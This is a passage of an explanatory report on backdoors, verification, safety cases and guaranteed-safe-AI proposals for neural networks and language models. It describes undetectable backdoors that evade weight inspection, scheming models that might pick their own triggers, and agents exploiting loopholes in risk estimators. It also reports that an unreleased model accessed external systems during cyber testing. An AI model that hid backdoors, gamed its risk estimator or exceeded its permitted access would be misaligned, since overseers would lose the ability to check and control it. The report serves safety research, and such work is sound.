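Indistinguishability obfuscation would extend such backdoors to far more networks. An obfuscator makes a program unreadable without changing what it does. Formally, if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. Loosely, the obfuscated code reveals only its input-output behaviour. Later researchers used this to plant backdoors in neural networks and language models that are undetectable even to someone who can read the weights.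 According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, this kind of obfuscation is still impractical.

An obfuscated network still has an explanation, which consists of the original program and the steps that disguised it. Extracting that explanation from the finished weights may be infeasible, so ARC wants to record each new piece of structure as training adds it.

### When defence is possible

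In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano and colleagues ask which kinds of function can be defended against backdoors. An attacker changes a function's output on a trigger but leaves it the same almost everywhere else. The defender must then recognise the trigger when given it as an input. The defender has a chance because the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger.

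If the attacker and the defender both have unlimited computing power, defence is exactly as hard as learning, which means reconstructing a function from examples of its outputs. The defender can train a copy on the suspect function's outputs for ordinary inputs. The copy will probably give the original function's answer on a random trigger, so a disagreement between the copy and the suspect function exposes the backdoor.

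With limited computing power, defence is strictly easier than learning: there are functions that one can defend but not efficiently learn. But defence is impossible for classes of functions rich enough to support obfuscation. ARC treats this result as an analogy for a model that behaves well in training and badly later. The analogy is imperfect because a scheming model might be able to choose its own trigger, which would make the defender's task harder.

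### Whether training hides structure by itself

In all these constructions, someone deliberately hides something. There is little published evidence on whether gradient descent does anything similar by itself. It seems unlikely to produce cryptographic concealment by accident, since obfuscation is impractical even for experts and ordinary training does not reward concealment. The title of *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) fits this view, because in a poisoning attack the attacker only supplies corrupted training examples and training itself creates the backdoor in the weights.

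However, a mechanism can be hard to find even without cryptography. The anomaly detectors fell short on some of the quirky models, which nobody had obfuscated. Training could also reward concealment if developers use a risk estimate as a training signal, because weights that make the estimate wrongly low would score as well as weights that make the model safe. ARC's plan involves this kind of training, so its estimator would have to stay accurate on networks selected for low estimates.

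### How each guarantee fares against concealment

A sound proof holds no matter who chose the weights, because it covers every input in the stated set, including any trigger in that set. Concealment can only keep a verifier from finding a proof, but it can do this even for honestly trained networks. Suppose a backdoor lets small input changes flip a network's answers, and no efficient algorithm can distinguish this network from an honestly trained one. An efficient, sound verifier never certifies the backdoored network as robust. If it often certified honestly trained networks, it could be used to distinguish them from backdoored ones, so it must fail to certify nearly all honestly trained networks.

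*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* makes the stronger claim that even unlimited computing power cannot distinguish its backdoored networks from honest ones. If so, the honest networks must have the same weaknesses almost as often, since otherwise an exhaustive search for weaknesses would tell the two apart. The attacker's advantage is knowing where the weaknesses are. An exact verifier would correctly reject most of the honest networks too.

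A bound from random testing also remains correct for the distribution the tester sampled. But that distribution will almost never produce the trigger, and an attacker who knows the trigger can make the model fail every time.

A heuristic estimate has no such protection. An efficient estimator given only the finished weights must return nearly the same value for an undetectably backdoored network as for an honestly trained one. Suppose it estimates the highest failure rate an attacker could cause, which is high for the backdoored network and low for the honestly trained one. The estimate must then be badly wrong for at least one of them, and it is impossible to tell which from the estimate alone.

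Advice recorded during training can avoid this limit, because it contains information that can no longer be recovered from the weights. But the estimate then depends on that record. If someone tampered with the seed or altered π, or if the explainer missed a mechanism, the estimate can be far too low without any warning.

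## What a weakened guarantee contributes to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A certificate for a neural network can be part of that evidence but not the whole argument, because it describes a mathematical function, and the safety case has to cover what happens when people use the system.

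### From a certificate to a claim about safety

Reluplex proved that 42 of the ACAS Xu networks never advise "clear of conflict" with an intruder directly ahead. To conclude that aircraft using these networks will not collide, one also needs three premises:

- The formal property captures the harm. A network that never says "clear of conflict" could still advise a turn into the intruder's path.
- The inputs in the proof match those in deployment. The proof covers two aircraft within a range of speeds and angles. It does not cover a third aircraft or a sensor that reports the wrong position.
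- The verified model is the deployed one. Someone may have retrained or compressed the network since the proof, and even the same weights can behave differently once rounding errors come in.

An exact proof needs these premises too. Weaker guarantees need additional premises, for example that the operator deploys the smoothed classifier, that test inputs have the same distribution as deployment inputs, or that a heuristic estimate has missed no important structure.

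Let p be the probability of harm over the whole deployment if the three premises hold, and let d1, d2 and d3 be the probabilities that each of them is false. Then

probability of harm ≤ p + d1 + d2 + d3

If each of the three premises has a 1% chance of being false, the bound on the probability of harm is 3% with an exact proof (p = 0) and 3.1% with a statistical guarantee at p = 0.1%. Replacing the statistical guarantee with a proof would barely change the safety case. Once p is small, further improvement has to come from making the premises more likely to be true. The bound is pessimistic, because a false premise does not always lead to harm.

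Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, describes how engineers used a formal verification tool to show that bugs would not crash the onboard software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would lower the chance of failure from 50% to 40%.

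Dickson also points out that the third premise is hard to check from outside. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet and receives a proof of its safety cannot tell whether the proof describes the system they are using.

### Failures across many uses

The probability p in the sum above has to cover the whole deployment, but most certificates bound the failure probability of a single use. A bound of one in a million allows up to 1,000 expected failures in a billion uses. That may be acceptable if a failure is a rude answer, but not if it is a working recipe for a pathogen.

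If uses fail independently with probability p each, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For p = 10^−6, the chance of at least one failure is 63% after a million uses and practically 100% after a billion. The table shows what a developer would need to keep that chance below 1%.

| Uses in deployment | Highest acceptable failure probability per use | Clean test runs needed at 95% confidence |
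|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion | 300 billion |

The test must always be about 300 times as long as the deployment. Releasing a model in stages and counting failure-free use as further testing does not avoid this, because each stage could add only one use for every 300 failure-free uses so far. Products that millions of people use every day cannot meet this standard by testing alone. If the developer can tolerate a few failures and fix their causes, much shorter tests are enough, so the severity of the harm largely determines whether a statistical guarantee is useful.

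### Ultra-high reliability and the limits of testing

Aviation faced this problem decades ago. Life-critical flight software is supposed to have a 10^−7 to 10^−9 probability of failing during a mission of 1 to 10 hours. In 1993 two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing can show that software is this reliable. A system with a failure probability of 10^−9 per 10-hour flight fails on average about once every 10^10 hours, or 1.14 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

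AI developers can run more copies than that, and a million copies would cut the wait to about 14 months. But someone has to judge every output, and Butler and Finelli note that checking an answer often takes much longer than producing it. The result would also apply only to the version tested.

Repairing the software as failures appear helps only to a limited extent. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the aviation standard, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

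Software engineers still broadly accept this conclusion. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* finds that one can scientifically justify only relatively modest levels of reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical systems but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Any claim of ultra-high reliability has to rest partly on reasoning about how the system works, which proofs and heuristic arguments are meant to supply.

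### Steps and layers of defence

Suppose an agent carries out a task in k steps, and an error at any step ruins the task. By the union bound, the probability of failure is at most the sum of the probabilities for the separate steps:

p1 + p2 + … + pk

Adding the failure probabilities of the steps gives an upper bound on the probability that at least one fails, however the steps depend on each other. For 1,000 steps at one in a million each, the bound is 0.1%, and assuming independence would lower it only to 0.09995%. The bound becomes useless when the individual probabilities are large. For 25 steps at 10% each, the sum is 250%, whereas if the steps were independent, the probability of at least one failure would be 93%.

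Independence matters far more when harm occurs only if several layers of defence fail together. Butler and Finelli consider a system that runs three versions of a program, written by separate teams, and takes a majority vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. With one input per second, the system's failure probability is then about 10^−8 per hour. Without independence, Butler and Finelli put it anywhere between zero and about 1%. (The upper limit is really about 0.5%, because each system failure uses up two failures of single versions.)

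Testing is unlikely to expose the mistake. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and a misunderstanding shared by the teams makes two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably find no joint failure. Testers who then assumed independence would think the system is over 300 times more reliable than it is.

Such shared errors do occur. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently.

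*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) shows how one might quantify the safety of an AI system by multiplying failure probabilities. If two redundant components fail independently, each with probability 1/n, both fail with probability 1/n². One of the paper's examples is an ensemble of models that detect malicious inputs. Models trained on similar data probably miss many of the same inputs, so independence is doubtful in that case. A heuristic argument would have the same weakness, because it would assume independence by default.

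### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues want the developers of dangerous systems to provide a quantitative safety guarantee, as engineers do for bridges and aircraft. In their design, a world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification within the world model. Without a world model, one can verify a system's outputs but not their effects.

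They rank verifiers by the strength of the guarantee:

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | no quantitative guarantee |
| 1–3 | tests, from improvised to standardised and randomised |
| 4–5 | an automated search for failures, at level 5 using the system's internal states |
| 6–7 | a search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 8 | such a search, with a bound on how much it has left uncovered |
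| 9 | a sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Strong guarantees require level 8 or above. Compact proofs and successful convex relaxations reach level 9, but only for narrow properties of the network itself. Heuristic estimates and bounds from random testing fall short of level 9 because either can be too low. However, the proposal's definition of a guarantee also allows an estimated upper bound that converges as computing power grows.

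The guarantee weakens if the world model may be wrong. If the model errs with probability at most ε at each step, regardless of what happened in earlier steps, then a policy proven safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 90% if ε is one in 10,000 and about 37% if ε is one in 1,000.

### Whether anyone can build the world model

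Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and nobody can describe the relevant parts of the world precisely enough in symbols. One proposed application is a machine that provably synthesises only harmless DNA. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus harms people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds adds that biologists do not know what much of human RNA does.

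The harm is also hard to define. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context, so even a perfect simulation would not settle whether a chatbot had produced misinformation.

Dickson also accuses the advocates of expecting failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe replies that the proposal requires only a quantified bound, and that the specification can allow some probability of harm. This correction is fair, but it does not answer the objection about the world model, because a bound of 1% also requires a trustworthy model.

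Two people who co-wrote the proposal reply that the model can be much simpler than Dickson assumes. In the discussion of *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Omohundro says that the DNA machine would only have to check each sequence against a list approved by a biosafety board. That makes the proof feasible, but the proof then doesn't cover whether a sequence is harmful, which the board has to judge.

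Ammann's post relies on over-approximation. The possibilities the world model allows must include what actually happens, but the model need not predict it exactly. For example, one could rule out infection by a virus by checking that none of its proteins can interact with a protein on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus in. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, just as a convex relaxation fails to certify some safe networks.

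However, one can prove that the larger set in a convex relaxation contains every output of the network, while nobody can prove in the same way that a biological model contains every real possibility. Ammann's test also covers only one route to harm. Dickson mentions others, such as inserting DNA directly into a cell with the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

Ammann would therefore add a runtime monitor, which compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a cautious backup controller if they diverge. This also shortens the period a proof has to cover, because the verifier may only need to show that the backup could still recover control two steps from now. The monitor is compatible with a guarantee because it tests whether the model is accurate, which the proof assumes. This answers a critic in the discussion who objects that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless.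 However, the monitor protects against a wrong model only if the first visible discrepancy comes early enough to prevent the harm.

Ammann concedes that the approach does not suit chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal specification of safety. Electrical grids and supply chains are better candidates. The same critic, who had been offered co-authorship of the proposal, called it "vaporware". Another commenter thought this was unfair because the research programme was less than a year old.

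### Bayesian bounds on harm

If no single world model is trustworthy, a system could consider many. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct. Nobody knows which member is right, but the highest risk that any of them predicts is an upper bound on the true risk. The system ignores theories that the data have made very unlikely, so that absurd ones don't set the bound.

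Suppose three theories started out equally likely, and the data have since changed their probabilities:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Predicted risk of an action |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 2% |
| C | 1% | 50% |

The average prediction, weighted by probability, is 0.77%. If C is true, this understates the risk by a factor of 65. Bengio and colleagues' rule keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all likelier ones. The highest risk among the theories it keeps is a valid bound at all times, with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

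α < δ × (initial probability of the true theory)

For 95% confidence, α must be below 0.0167. A value just under this limit excludes C and gives a bound of 2%. For 99% confidence, α must be below 0.0033, so the rule keeps C and the bound rises to 50%.

The guarantee holds only if the true theory is among the candidates from the start. Choosing α also requires knowing that theory's initial probability, at least roughly. In practice there would be far more than three theories, each with a tiny initial probability, so α would have to be tiny too.

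Bengio and colleagues tested the rule in a simple game with 1,024 equally likely theories. An agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps, and a reward above a hidden threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. When α was close to 0, the rule rejected nearly every action, which kept the agent safe but earned it little reward. When α was close to 1, explosions were frequent. The formula requires an α below 0.00005 for 95% confidence, which is at the cautious end of the range. Even a guardrail that knew the true theory allowed many explosions when it accepted risks of up to 10% per step, because a 10% risk repeated over 25 steps gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

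Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for realistic problems. Bengio and colleagues propose estimating them with neural networks, and they list the resulting errors as an open problem. They also ask how to ensure that the agent has not learned to exploit loopholes in the risk estimator. The safety case would then also need evidence about the risk estimator.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

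The largest test of these ideas was meant to be Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to Ammann's programme thesis, it set out in early 2024 to show that frontier AI can deliver economic value in safety-critical domains. One part, Technical Area 2, was meant to develop the machine learning for a general-purpose workflow. ARIA planned to fund a single team for its second phase, from early 2026 to the end of 2027, and DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists a budget of £18 million.

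ARIA cancelled that phase before choosing a team. ARIA (2025) said it would more likely than not have selected nobody, because it now expected many of the necessary AI capabilities to arrive soon without a dedicated team. The cancellation removed the planned demonstration that the approach works, but given ARIA's reason, it is not evidence that the approach failed.

As of 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes a programme that builds tools for mathematical assurance and applies them first to cybersecurity. Dalrymple is now a technical advisor and Ammann the programme director. The new focus avoids much of Dickson's objection because software is already a system of symbols, but it leaves the hardest premises, those about people and the physical world, largely untested. In the discussion of Ammann's post, critics welcomed more secure software but said it wasn't an AI safety agenda. Others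 replied that secure software would make powerful models harder to steal.

### What developers accept as evidence

Most of the evidence currently comes from testing. An early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the non-profit AI evaluator METR, found that companies typically planned to evaluate models during training, before deployment and after deployment. They also intended to explore oversight by third parties or boards.

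Many of these evaluations support an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it lacks the skill to cause serious harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique of frontier safety cases, cites a template for making this argument about cyberattacks. The argument doesn't depend on a guarantee about how the model behaves, but it fails once the model acquires the skill. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that models were reaching this point in August 2026.

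A safety case for a capable model has to show that safeguards will contain it or that it will not misuse its abilities. eWeek reports that OpenAI tightened its sandboxes, network access and permissions, and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. Such controls on the model's surroundings reduce the harm a failure can cause, but they do not bound how often the model fails.

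The law has also begun to shape what developers publish. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) released its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices align with California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The framework draws on risk-management standards such as ISO 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI and does not require proofs about a model.

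It is unclear whether any frontier safety case has relied on a convex relaxation, a smoothing certificate or a heuristic estimate. None would be easy to apply to a whole frontier model. Relaxations do not yet scale to one, smoothing certificates for text cover a few edits to a prompt, and ARC's estimators work mainly on random networks. Statistical bounds are much closer to current practice, because any evaluation that counts failures on a random sample already produces the data needed to compute one.

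A stronger certificate is more realistic for a small component, such as a controller or a gatekeeper that checks each action before it takes effect. Even there, the developer has to plan for verification from the beginning. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* concludes from work on aircraft that formal verification is tractable only if engineers design the system to suit it. A safety case could then combine a proof about the gatekeeper with test results for the model behind it, if harmful actions cannot bypass the gatekeeper.
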